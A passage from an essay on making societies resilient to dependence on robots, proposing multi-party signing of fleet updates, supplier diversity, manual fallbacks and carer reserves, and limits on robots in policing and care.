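A law could make a fleet harder to seize by requiring several independent parties to sign each major update. The organisation that manages the internet's address system already has a similar rule, under which at least three of seven trusted people must be present to use the key that protects the system's central directory. Robot suppliers could share signing power with a regulator and a body representing owners. Collecting signatures would delay updates, which is dangerous when a security flaw needs fixing. An emergency fix could therefore take effect on the supplier's signature alone and expire after three days unless the others approve it.

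Buying from several suppliers also helps, but only if their robots don't all run on the same AI model or cloud service.

Services should also be able to continue when robots stop. When the WannaCry attack disabled computers in Britain's health service in 2017, hospital staff went back to pen and paper. The US Navy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly in case an enemy disrupted satellite navigation.

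Care would be harder because it needs people as well as skills. In the earlier example, a robot lets a home run a shift with four assistants instead of six. If the robot fails in one home, an agency may be able to find two replacements, but if a faulty update stops the robots in 100 such homes, the homes need 200 extra people on the same shift. A drill in a single home would not reveal this problem, so a region should occasionally practise with many homes at once. It should also keep a paid reserve of trained carers. Both would use some of the money the robots save.

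### Limits agreed in advance

Societies can also set limits before they depend on robots. A country might ban armed police robots, or forbid any supplier from providing more than a third of the robots in its hospitals. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations, but reversed the decision a week later after public protests. The reversal was easy partly because the police did not yet rely on such robots.

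Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps because competition keeps rewarding those who break them. Binder expects that if some countries refused automated industry, another would accept it and become much richer. Both arguments apply most strongly to goods and weapons. A country that limits robot factories may lose exports and military strength, but one that reserves arrests for human officers loses very little to its rivals. Care homes compete mostly with other homes nearby, so a national rule can bind them all. Limits on robots in policing and care, and on suppliers' market share, are therefore more likely to last than a general limit on robots, although they would not restrain a rival country's automated arms industry.
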